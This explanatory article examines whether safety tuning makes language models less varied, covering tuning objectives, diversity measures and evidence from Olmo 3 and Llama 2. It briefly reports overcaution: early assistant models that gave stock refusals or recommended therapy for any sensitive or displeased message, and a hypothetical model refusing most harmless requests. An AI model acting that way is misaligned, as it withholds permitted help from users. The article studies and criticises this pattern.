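# Does Safety Training Make Language Models Less Varied? Mechanisms, Evidence and Tuning Objectives

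## How tuning changes what a language model says

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, which produces a *base model*. Further training, usually called post-training or tuning, turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and refuses dangerous requests.

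Tuned models usually give less varied answers than their base models. When the drop is large, researchers call it *diversity collapse*. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) sampled sixteen stories per writing prompt from versions of Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. They then estimated how many different stories each set of sixteen effectively contained, and found about 6.9 for the base model and about 2.6 for each of the two fully tuned versions. However, an AI judge preferred the tuned models' stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons.

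One explanation for the loss of variety is that the same mechanism that makes dangerous answers less likely also makes unusual ones less likely. Whether this is right depends on what each stage of tuning rewards and which stages address safety.

### Answers as probabilities

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens written so far, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. This is *sampling*. The probability of a complete answer $y$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

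$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A language model $\pi$ assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. These probabilities make up its *output distribution* for that prompt. A single answer gives little information about this distribution, because two models can have the same most likely answer but otherwise different distributions.

*Temperature* is a setting of the sampling program and does not change the model. At temperature $T$, the program raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose a model completes "My favourite fruit is the" with probabilities of 60% for apple, 30% for mango and 10% for quince. A temperature of 1 leaves these figures unchanged. They become 78%, 20% and 2% at 0.5, and 47%, 33% and 19% at 2, but their order is the same at every temperature.

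Many programs also apply a cut-off known as top-p, which keeps only the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to $p$. Karouzos and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6 with a top-p of 0.95. At that temperature, quince would drop to just under 4% and apple and mango together would pass 95%, so the cut-off would exclude quince. Because the sampler can remove variety that the model still has, the team used the same settings for every model, even though the base model's recommended temperature is 1.0. Raising the temperature makes every unlikely token more likely, including nonsensical ones, and Karouzos and colleagues cite earlier work finding that it cannot recover variety lost in training.

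### From raw text to example answers

Pretraining rewards a model only for assigning high probability to the token that came next in the training text. The resulting model continues documents and has no particular tendency to answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model continued with George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organizations and the 2009 calendar.

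Base models are now trained on some assistant-style text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes deliberately adding instructions and worked reasoning late in base training to prepare the model for tuning. Comparing such a base model with its tuned version therefore misses any effect that material has already had.

Lambert's summary lists three tuning methods: supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) continues next-token training on pairs of a prompt $x$ and an example answer $y^*$, which raises $\log \pi(y^* \mid x)$. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and built an SFT set of about 13,000 prompts (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). For the Instruct version of Olmo 3, Ettinger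 and colleagues used about 2.15 million prompts, and other language models wrote many of the answers.

*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) points out that SFT treats the one example answer as the only right one, even when several would do. If the example for the fruit prompt is "apple", training makes "mango" and "quince" less likely, even though they are also acceptable answers.

### Learning from comparisons

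Choosing the better of two answers is often easier than writing a good one. *Preference tuning* uses such choices. In its older form, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers first train a *reward model*, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, the reward $r(x,y)$. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, ties rewards to choices as follows:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

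The predicted chance that a rater picks the first answer depends only on the difference between the two rewards. It is 73% if the first answer's reward is one point higher and 88% if it is two points higher. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the raters' choices as closely as possible.

In reinforcement learning, the language model samples answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm raises the probability of answers that score well. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, then ran reinforcement learning on about 31,000 prompts that needed no human answers. The reward only estimates what a particular group of raters likes, and the contractors in this study agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

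*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) does without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the language model can be trained on the pairs themselves, by minimizing

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad g(y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

averaged over the data. Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ the rejected one, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a fixed copy of the model from before this stage, $\beta$ a positive constant and $\sigma$ the function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into a probability. The quantity $g(y)$ measures how much more likely an answer has become since this stage began. The formula is the Bradley–Terry model again, with $\beta\,g(y)$ in place of the reward. Minimizing it makes the preferred answer gain on the rejected one.

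### Rewards from automatic checks

When a program can check the answers to a task, *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* uses that program in place of the reward model. In Olmo 3, the mathematics checker compares the final result with a reference and returns 1 or 0, while the code checker runs tests. The algorithm samples a group of answers to the same prompt and makes each one more or less likely depending on how far its reward is above or below the group's average. Two correct solutions get the same reward however different they are, so finding a second method brings no extra credit.

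*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes the trade-off between the two sources of reward. Learned reward models can be used for almost any task but can be opaque. Automatic checks are reliable, but they only work when the outcome can be checked, which isn't the case for a poem or a piece of advice. Developers therefore combine the two. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, still uses reinforcement learning against a learned reward model for open-ended quality, and Ettinger and colleagues had a language model grade general chat from 0 to 1.

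### The common objective

RLHF and DPO, different as they look, aim at the same target. Rafailov and colleagues write it in this form:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The model being trained is $\pi$. The prompt $x$ comes from a collection $D$, the model samples the answer $y$, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average reward over both. The *reference model* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model at the start of this stage of tuning. The Kullback–Leibler or *KL divergence*, $D_{\text{KL}}$, measures how much one distribution differs from another, and the *regularization strength* $\beta$ sets how large the penalty is for moving away from the reference model. A large $\beta$ keeps the tuned model close to its starting point, and when $\beta$ is zero only the reward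 matters.

The reference is normally the model after SFT, so the penalty can preserve the variety that remains at that point but does not restore what SFT removed.

KL divergence is not symmetric, and its two directions treat a lost answer very differently:

$$\text{Reverse KL:}\quad D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

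$$\text{Forward KL:}\quad D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}$$

The common objective uses reverse KL, which *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) compares with forward KL. Reverse KL averages over the tuned model's answers, so it penalizes answers that are unlikely under the reference model. Forward KL averages over the reference model's answers, so it penalizes the tuned model for no longer giving them. If the fruit example is the reference and tuning removes quince but keeps apple and mango at two to one, the reverse KL is about 0.1, a mild penalty, while the forward KL is infinite.

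Developers do not always want a more spread-out distribution. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports that reverse KL worked better than forward KL for training a small model on mathematics, probably because forward KL kept the distribution too spread out for mathematical reasoning.

According to Rafailov and colleagues, the KL penalty keeps the model in the region where the reward model is accurate, and preserves diversity by stopping the model from settling on single high-reward answers. But Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set the penalty's weight to 0.001 and said it might be unnecessary. The divergence in their runs typically stayed below 100, so the penalty was typically less than 0.1 reward points. A difference of 0.1 points raises the chance of winning a comparison from 50% to 52.5%.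 Ettinger and colleagues dropped the KL penalty from reinforcement learning and saw no instability as a result.

### Where safety comes in

*Safety training* is the part of tuning whose stated aim is to make harmful outputs less likely. It is rarely a separate stage. In SFT, it uses dangerous requests paired with safe answers, often *refusals*, which decline the request.

Safety training can use preference data, which consists of comparisons between a model's answers. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had crowdworkers make these comparisons in two tasks. In the first, the workers asked a model for help and picked the more helpful answer. In the second, they tried to provoke the model and picked the more *harmful* answer, which the researchers then treated as the worse one in training. The first round produced 44,000 comparisons of helpfulness and 42,000 of harmlessness, and the researchers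 trained one reward model on both sets combined.

Bai and colleagues note that a model can probably get a very good harmlessness score by answering harmful requests with a stock line such as "I can't answer that", because it only has to recognize those requests. Many of their early models repeated the same exaggerated responses to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The team concluded that it had optimized too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness, and it partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

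Reinforcement learning can also reward safety. In *ReSI* (2026), an answer to a harmful prompt earns a reward of 1 if its safety score is within a set limit and 0 otherwise. An answer to a harmless prompt must also comply fully with the request to earn the reward, so a model that refuses everything loses reward on harmless prompts.

The share of safety data differs a great deal from one tuning recipe to the next. Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness during training, even for potentially harmful requests, and put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. Olmo 3's developers, unusually, published their whole training mixture. The table shows the safety share of each Instruct stage, the 7-billion-parameter model's score on the developers' safety tests, and the change in diversity that Karouzos and colleagues found. They measured diversity as the average distance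 in meaning between answers to the same prompt, across 15 tasks.

| Stage of Olmo 3 Instruct | Prompts | Of which safety | Safety score afterwards | Change in diversity (% of base model's) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 2,152,112 | 110,295 (5%) | 89.5 | −38 |
| DPO | 259,922 | 26,671 (10%) | 89.9 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | 171,950 | no safety category | 87.6 | −5 |

Safety training may have contributed to the 23-point fall in diversity in the DPO row, even though the safety score barely moved. That stage included more than 26,000 safety prompts, which could have changed the answers without changing the score. But the preference pairs don't isolate the effect of safety training. For many of them, Ettinger and colleagues took the preferred answer from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a model with 0.6 billion, so training on such a pair for a dangerous request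 also teaches the other differences between a large model's prose and a small one's.

The opposite comparison has the same weakness. Olmo 3 models that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average. They skipped the stages that contain the safety data, but those stages also contain the example answers, the chat style and the preference pairs. The gap between a base model and a chat model combines all these influences, so measuring it more precisely won't show how much each one contributes.

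Measuring how much of the loss of variety comes from safety training requires models that differ in their safety data and in as little else as possible. Bai and colleagues trained some models on helpfulness comparisons alone and others on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and found the first group far easier to provoke into harmful answers. They also observed that models tuned by reinforcement learning typically have much narrower output distributions, but they described this as a general effect of the method. This leaves open whether the loss of variety comes from the safety part of tuning or from something else that developers train alongside it.

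## What output diversity is and how it is measured

When comparing the diversity of models that differ only in their safety data, the result can depend heavily on the measure used. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) sampled ten answers from a tuned model to each of 790 factual questions and calculated the share of questions where all ten counted as the same. The share was 40% when Liu grouped answers by shared letter pairs, and 79% when a second neural network grouped the same answers by meaning.

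### Kinds of diversity

*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2020) distinguishes diversity of form from diversity of content. Crowdworkers wrote sets of replies to questions such as "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?" One set included "Pretty much everything" and "Nothing, really", while another included "Not much" and "It was pretty dull". Both sets vary in wording, but only the first varies much in meaning.

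Answers can also differ in logical stance, as when one supports a new tax and another opposes it. In programming and mathematics, they can solve the same problem in different ways. For example, two programs may sort the same list correctly using different algorithms.

All of these compare answers to a single prompt. A model can also be repetitive across prompts, for example by giving every story the same moral. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025) point out in *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* that averages can hide the difference between these two levels in simulated populations. In the human experiment they built on, each person twice picked the colour they most associated with a word. If half the picks are red and half are blue, the population may consist of two groups with firm choices or of people who all waver between the colours. Only the repeated picks can distinguish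 these cases.

Similarity among one model's answers is also different from similarity between different models' answers, and *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports both. It found that rewording the prompt made little difference. Answers to the same prompt had an average similarity in meaning of 0.82, on a scale with a maximum of 1, and answers to paraphrases of it averaged 0.78. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) found less variety when models answered in a format meant for software than in chat.

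Finally, a model can spread several views across its answers or include them all in each answer. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models. 132 of the answers contained several metaphors. With every metaphor in every answer counted, the collection was as varied as a set of about 6.2 equally common metaphors. Among the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, the figure was 1.9, because 85% of them compared time to a river.

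*Output diversity*, without further qualification, means how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ in content.

### Entropy and groups of meanings

*Entropy* measures how spread out a distribution is:

$$H = -\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

Entropy, $H$, is zero when one answer has all the probability. Its exponential, $e^H$, is the *effective number* of answers, which equals $n$ when $n$ answers are equally likely. The fruit prompt, with apple at 60%, mango at 30% and quince at 10%, has about 2.5 effective answers. At a temperature of 0.5, it has about 1.8.

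For longer answers this breaks down, because "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris" count as two. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) therefore puts answers with the same meaning into one group $c$, adds up their probabilities and takes the entropy over groups:

$$SE(x) = -\sum_c p(c \mid x)\, \log p(c \mid x), \qquad p(c \mid x) = \sum_{y \in c} \pi(y \mid x)$$

Researchers estimate this *semantic entropy* from samples because nobody can list every possible answer. The estimate's accuracy depends on how the answers are grouped. A common rule groups two answers together if a classifier labels each as implying the other. This rule can be too strict. In an example from *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024), it separates two descriptions of mammals because one adds "like humans and dogs". *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty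 Quantification* (2025) compared several automatic methods with a human's groupings, and none matched them fully.

Liu's measure, the *single-cluster rate*, is a cruder relative of semantic entropy:

$$\text{SCR} = \frac{\text{prompts whose samples all fall into one group}}{\text{all prompts}}$$

The rate is easy to interpret, but it detects only total collapse, so nine identical answers and one different one count the same as ten different answers. It is also sensitive to settings. Liu's rate varied between 28% and 55% when the cut-off for letter overlap was moved between 0.3 and 0.5, and in a smaller test it was 62% at a temperature of 0.3 and 38% at 1.5. Like semantic entropy, it does not measure whether answers are true, since ten repetitions of a mistake score the same as ten repetitions of the right answer.

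### Distinct n-grams

An *n-gram* is a run of $n$ consecutive words, and the simplest measure of wording is the share of n-grams that are different from one another:

$$\text{distinct-}n = \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-grams}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-grams}}$$

"The cat sat" and "the cat ran" contain four two-word runs between them, three of them different, so the score is 0.75. Long answers repeat common phrases and score lower for that reason alone. Karouzos and colleagues correct for this by dividing the number of different n-grams, $U$, by the number that $T$ random draws from a vocabulary of size $V$ would be expected to produce:

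$$\text{EAD}_n = \frac{U}{V\left(1 - \left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{T}\right)}$$

Neither version measures meaning. Tevet and Berant asked workers to write sets with high or low diversity of content, while varying the wording in both. Distinct n-grams could not distinguish the two kinds of set, but human raters could. In pilot tests, however, the raters marked down varied sets that were badly written, and they struggled with more than ten answers at once.

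### Distances between answers

An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get lists pointing in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings, $\cos(e_i, e_j)$, is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. For $K$ answers, the *mean pairwise distance* is:

$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

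This is the measure behind the Olmo 3 percentages in the previous section. It increases less with each doubling of the number of groups. In a large sample that splits evenly into unrelated groups, two groups give a distance of 0.5, four give 0.75 and eight give 0.875. It also captures little of the distribution's shape. Two equal groups get about the same score as one group with 71% of the answers and a long tail of answers that are all different.

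A similarity score also needs a baseline. *Artificial Hivemind* treated similarities above 0.8 as a sign of convergence and compared them with the similarity of answers to unrelated prompts, typically about 0.11. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was already 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. Human answers would make a better baseline, but when the team ran a small pilot, they suspected that most of the submissions came from language models.

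Other similarity measures can replace the cosine. To measure logical stance, Karouzos and colleagues use a classifier that estimates whether one answer implies or contradicts another. They subtract the probability of contradiction from the probability of implication, average over all pairs and subtract the result from 1. Answers that imply one another score near 0, unrelated ones near 1, and contradictory ones above 1. Two opposite views on a tax may have close embeddings because they share a topic, but this score separates them. For programs, they compare the sets of structural fragments $S_i$ and $S_j$ in two working solutions, with distance $1 - |S_i \cap S_j| / |S_i \cup S_j|$. A cosmetic change of structure can increase this distance even when both solutions use the same idea.

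### The Vendi score

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, turn pairwise similarities into an effective number. They put the similarities of $n$ answers into an $n \times n$ matrix $K$, with ones on the diagonal, and compute the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $K/n$. The eigenvalues add up to 1, like probabilities, and each one measures how much of the collection lies along one independent direction of variation. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

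$$VS = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

For two answers with similarity $s$, the eigenvalues are $(1+s)/2$ and $(1-s)/2$. If the answers are unrelated, both eigenvalues are 0.5 and the score is 2. If they are identical, the eigenvalues are 1 and 0 and the score is 1. For four answers with pairwise similarity $s$, one eigenvalue is $(1+3s)/4$ and the other three are $(1-s)/4$.

| Similarity of every pair | Vendi score, two answers | Vendi score, four answers |
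|---|---|---|
| 1 (identical) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 0 (unrelated) | 2 | 4 |

Four answers that form two unrelated pairs of duplicates score 2, the number of distinct answers. Unlike the mean distance, the score doubles whenever the number of unrelated groups doubles.

The middle row shows how the score can undercount ideas. If different ideas typically have a similarity of 0.7, four of them score 2.2, and sixteen score only about 3.9. So the Olmo 3 base model's score of 6.9 is not a literal count of different stories, and scores from different embedding models are not comparable. The score also ignores quality, so sixteen samples of unrelated gibberish would score very high. Friedman and Dieng advise using it alongside a measure of quality, while *Quality-Weighted Vendi Scores And Their Application To Diverse Experimental Design* (2024) builds the quality of each item into the score.

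Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 measures on sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. They separately varied the number of topics, how evenly the sentences covered them, and how far apart the topics were. No measure responded to only one of these changes. Mean pairwise distance did worse than several others, including the Vendi score, and the changes it detected poorly depended on the embedding model. The ranking may not carry over to sixteen stories, because these sets contained single sentences and were far larger than the ten to fifty answers per prompt in the studies above.

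### Unusual, wrong and dangerous

An answer is *unusual* if answers with its content have a low probability under some reference distribution, such as that of the base model or of human writers. The definition uses content rather than exact wording because almost any long text is extremely improbable word for word. An answer is *wrong* if it fails the task's standard of correctness, and *dangerous* if someone could cause serious harm by using or following it.

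These properties can occur in any combination:

| | Harmless | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Common and correct | Paris is the capital of France | Accurate, widely copied instructions for making a weapon |
| Common and wrong | Bats are blind | Put a spoon in the mouth of someone having a seizure |
| Unusual and correct | A valid proof by a route that textbooks never take | A working attack on a software flaw that nobody has fixed |
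| Unusual and wrong | Napoleon was born in Norway | An invented drug dose, ten times too high |

Some tasks, such as writing a poem, have no standard of correctness, so an unusual output can be harmless, and it can't be wrong.

Diversity differs from all three because it is a property of a set of answers. Sixteen dinner suggestions can be diverse even if each is ordinary, but not if they all repeat the same bizarre one.

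### Hard cases

Suppose a model declines the same request sixteen times without repeating a sentence. The refusals would score high on distinct n-grams, but a good method of grouping by meaning would put them all in one group. Output diversity is low because the content is the same. It would be higher if the refusals differed in substance, for instance if one gave the number of a crisis line and another explained the law.

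Retelling a story in synonyms varies the wording but adds little variety of content. Karouzos and colleagues' data show a similar pattern in stories from the Olmo 3 version trained to reason before answering. Its wording score was 0.80, up from 0.23 for the base model, while the distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. But the score for logical stance was still 1.12, so the stories were probably not just retellings. They seem to have had similar themes but different events.

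If a model gives sixteen different wrong answers to 17 × 24, its output is as diverse as sixteen answers can be, but the variety is useless. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measure the distance between answers twice, once over all answers and once over only the correct ones. This helps to separate diversity lost by removing errors from diversity lost among correct answers. The second measure needs at least two correct answers, so it leaves out the prompts a model most often gets wrong. A Vendi score over correct answers is also biased, because its maximum is the number of correct answers, which is higher for more accurate models.

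### Keeping refusals out of the score

A test might have 80 harmless prompts and 20 harmful ones, with a model giving four effective answers to each. If safety training makes the model refuse every harmful prompt, and the refusals to each count as one effective answer, the average falls from 4 to 3.4. That is a 15% loss of measured diversity, even if the model's answers to harmless prompts are as varied as before. A less safe model that sometimes refused harmful prompts and sometimes complied would score higher. Averaging over both kinds of prompt would therefore make safety and diversity look opposed, whatever the training did to ordinary answers.

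*Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) documents a related mix-up in tests for social bias. One tool looks for words from a dictionary of offensive terms, which includes "can". The software splits "can't" into "can" and "t", so every refusal matched the dictionary. On one dataset, the tool's bias ratio was 0.79 without refusals and 1.18 with them. Removing "can" from the dictionary lowered the ratio with refusals to 0.77.

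The remedy is to sort the prompts before testing, then report refusals on the harmful ones and diversity on the harmless ones. Diversity on the harmless prompts should be reported both with and without refusals. If a model refuses a harmless request in twelve of sixteen samples and gives a different answer in each of the other four, its effective number is 4 without the refusals and about 2.5 with the refusals counted as one group. Together, the two figures show that the model can still give varied answers but usually refuses. Liu notes that in commercial products, a separate moderation filter can add uniform refusals that don't come from the model.

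### When variation is wanted

Whether a high diversity score is desirable depends on the task. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) distinguishes four contexts. When a user wants a fact, variation in substance counts as error. When the user wants a story or a list of ideas, variation counts as creativity. When answers portray people or cultures, variation counts as fair representation, because a model that always defaults to the majority group leaves out everyone else. When a request is dangerous, variation counts as a safety failure, because a model that refuses nine times and complies the tenth has still given the harmful answer.

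A diversity score is least informative about representation because, as Karouzos and colleagues point out, it can show that a distribution has narrowed without showing which perspectives have disappeared.

Several contexts can apply to one question, as in Dhingra's example of a user who asks how to manage severe chronic pain. The medical facts should be the same in every answer, and no answer should suggest a dangerous dose, but the user benefits from a range of treatments. Dhingra describes safety as a context that favours sameness, which is too broad if it means whole answers should be the same. The safety requirement applies to each answer separately, so sixteen answers can all avoid dangerous doses while recommending different treatments, such as physiotherapy, medication or a pain clinic. Dhingra likewise allows programs to differ as long as they all produce the correct result.

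## The argument that removing dangerous outputs removes unusual ones

The explanation that blames safety training for lost variety starts from a picture of the output distribution. Ordinary answers have most of the probability, and a long tail of improbable answers contains both the dangerous and the original ones. Cutting off the tail to get rid of the dangerous answers would then remove the original ones as well. Step by step, the argument is:

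1. Dangerous outputs and unusual outputs both lie in the improbable part of a base model's output distribution.
2. Safety training cannot tell them apart, so it makes that whole part less likely.
3. The variety that tuned models lose comes from that part.

The conclusion is that the same process removes both dangerous outputs and unusual ones (the *single-mechanism claim*). If this is true, developers cannot make a model safer without making its outputs less varied.

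The premises justify "have to" only if no method could remove dangerous outputs while keeping unusual ones. If safety training merely happens to treat the two alike today, a better method could separate them.

### Who has argued it

The most abstract version of this argument is in a very short paper, *A Banal Account of a Safety-Creativity Tradeoff in Generative AI* (Varshney and Varshney, 2023). It defines creative work as both good and novel, and measures novelty by how much adding the work to a collection of earlier works changes the collection's distribution. On average, higher quality means lower novelty, so a curve marks the limit of the combinations of quality and novelty a system can reach. The paper argues that safety makes creativity harder because any constraint shrinks the region under this curve.

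A simplified version for single works shows how much follows from this. Let $A$ be all possible works, $S$ the safe ones among them, $q(a)$ the quality of a work and $n(a)$ its novelty. For any required quality $q_0$ that some safe work reaches:

$$\max_{a \in S,\; q(a) \ge q_0} n(a) \;\le\; \max_{a \in A,\; q(a) \ge q_0} n(a)$$

At a given quality, the most novel safe work can't be more novel than the most novel work overall, because every safe work is also in $A$. But the two are equally novel whenever the most novel work of that quality is safe. A ban on bomb-making instructions, for example, probably doesn't limit how novel a sonnet can be. The inequality gives the direction of the effect but not its size, and Varshney and Varshney did no experiment to measure it.

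They are also not very worried about the trade-off, because they expect that applications which need safety, such as writing boilerplate, mostly don't need creativity. They conclude that most natural applications remain feasible. They mention that people are often more creative under constraints, but treat this as separate from the statistical limit.

Their argument differs from the single-mechanism claim in two ways. It applies even to a perfect filter that removes only dangerous works, so it does not depend on the filter confusing dangerous works with unusual ones. It also concerns how novel individual works are compared with earlier ones, rather than output diversity.

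Popular essays in 2026 argued more bluntly that tuning pulls a model towards the middle of its distribution and discards rare, precise words, and that safety and helpfulness tuning make this worse by penalizing unconventional language. *A New Kind Of Creative Poverty* (Wang, 2026) compares the training of language models with the rewards and punishments that governed the Chinese internet. Training that has nothing to do with safety also uses rewards and punishments, even though the comparison brings censorship to mind.

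Other writers explain dull AI prose differently. Sun (2026), in *why LLMs are bad writers but good editors*, gives three reasons: good writing is hard to evaluate, it requires real-life experience, and it isn't a business priority, so other post-training goals interfere with it. Safety could be one of those goals, but Sun does not single it out. In *Why AI writing is mid*, published on Interconnects, Lambert lists several causes. Style competes with helpfulness, clarity and honesty. Developers optimize for an average user, which suppresses quirks, and the people who produce training data are often paid per item, so they have little reason to spend time on a rich answer. Lambert does not list refusals. The cause closest to safety is neutrality, since developers train models not to express strong opinions on sensitive topics.

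Researchers make the connection too. Dhingra writes that homogenization in creative tasks is widely attributed to post-training "driven by safety objectives", and cites three studies. By Dhingra's description, one found that essays people wrote with a tuned model were less varied than essays written with a base model, and another compared model-written essays with human ones. Neither comparison separates the effect of safety objectives from that of the rest of tuning.

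### The Llama 2 comparison

*Creativity Has Left the Chat* (Mohammadi, 2024) is a good example of the evidence that people usually cite. It compared the 7-billion-parameter base model of Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta, with the chat model that Meta made from it. Both ran at a temperature of 1.

Mohammadi ran three experiments. In the first, each model invented 100 customers, giving each a name, age, nationality and personality type, and wrote each one's review of a coffee machine that connects to a smartwatch. In the second, each model continued the words "Grace Hopper was" 200 times. In the third, each model wrote 100 continuations of a sentence about the head of a startup, and Mohammadi recorded the probabilities of the five most likely tokens at every step.

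| Measure | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Personality types among the customers (of 16) | 16 | 6 |
| Ages of the customers | under 10 to nearly 70 | 28 to 35 |
| Gender of the customers | about 80% male | nearly all female |
| Average similarity of the Grace Hopper texts, based on shared words | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Average entropy over the five likeliest tokens (bits) | 1.48 | 0.96 |

The entropies correspond to about 2.8 and 1.9 equally likely tokens. The base model's reviews ranged from scathing to delighted, while almost all of the chat model's received the scoring tool's most positive score.

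The difference between the models is large, but the study can't show that safety training caused it. Meta trained its chat model with supervised fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning, using a reward that combined scores from a helpfulness model and a safety model. Mohammadi had no chat model trained without the safety reward to compare it with.

Mohammadi's proposed explanation also does not depend on safety. In a simplified example, a model chooses between two names for a chatbot, each with a probability of 50%. One reward of 1 raises the chosen name's probability to 73%, and further rewards can push it higher, even though the other name is acceptable. The real algorithm has limits that the example leaves out. Mohammadi concludes that tuning blocks many continuations that have nothing to do with toxic or biased content. This may well be right, but a reward that measured only helpfulness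 would have the same effect.

### Dangerous answers are often the likely ones

The first premise confuses rarity among all texts with rarity among a model's responses to a particular prompt. Instructions for making a weapon are rare among all texts, mainly because few documents are about making weapons. But a model's output distribution depends on the prompt, so when a prompt asks for those instructions, a model that has learned to continue documents may well produce them.

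Suppose that one prompt in 100,000 asks how to make a weapon, and that a base model explains how 80% of the time. These explanations make up less than one in 100,000 of the model's outputs, but they are the most likely response to such prompts. Safety training has to make refusal, which is unlikely in the base model, the usual response, whereas removing unlikely responses would make refusal even rarer.

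The premise is more plausible for harmful answers to harmless requests. A model might suggest a poisonous mushroom in one recipe out of 10,000. With ten million recipe requests a day, that would be a thousand dangerous answers, all from the tail of the model's distribution. Safety training that targets such cases has to act on improbable outputs, and some unusual but excellent recipes may be similar to the dangerous ones.

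Judging rarity by exact wording can make the argument's premise look truer than it is, because dangerous, original and ordinary outputs all count as rare by that standard.

### Trimming the tail would not make a model safe

Lowering the sampling temperature suppresses improbable outputs regardless of their content. If safety training worked the same way, sampling a base model at a low temperature could replace it without further training. But in the weapon example, a lower temperature would make the model explain more often. If we treat the answer as a single choice between explaining and declining, a temperature of 0.5 would raise the share of explanations from 80% to 94%.

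Mohammadi's results also suggest that tuning has a different effect from lowering the temperature. The chat model's continuations about Grace Hopper fell into four groups, including biographical sketches and lists of interesting facts. When Mohammadi interrupted one of these texts with the words "She was not", the model produced a few improbable tokens and then returned to a familiar version. The base model did not settle into such patterns even at low temperatures.

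In safety training, a rater or classifier judges which of two answers has more harmful content, without considering how probable either answer was. A harmless unusual answer can still lose probability if the reward model wrongly scores it as harmful, or if the network generalizes too broadly from harmful examples. Both are plausible, but they depend mostly on how closely the answer resembles harmful material. A thriller about a poisoner should therefore be at greater risk than a love poem with an odd metaphor, even if the poem is less probable.

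Evidence that reward models, or the raters behind them, penalize text simply for being unfamiliar could support the second premise, since improbable outputs would then be penalized directly. But a rater can have the same preference when choosing the better of two birthday poems, so it isn't specific to safety.

### Tuned models drop common answers and favour some rare ones

If tuning removed the improbable part of the distribution, tuned models should give the base model's most common answers even more often. Some of Mohammadi's results fit this prediction. The ages the base model generated were centred around 30, and the chat model generated only ages close to that.

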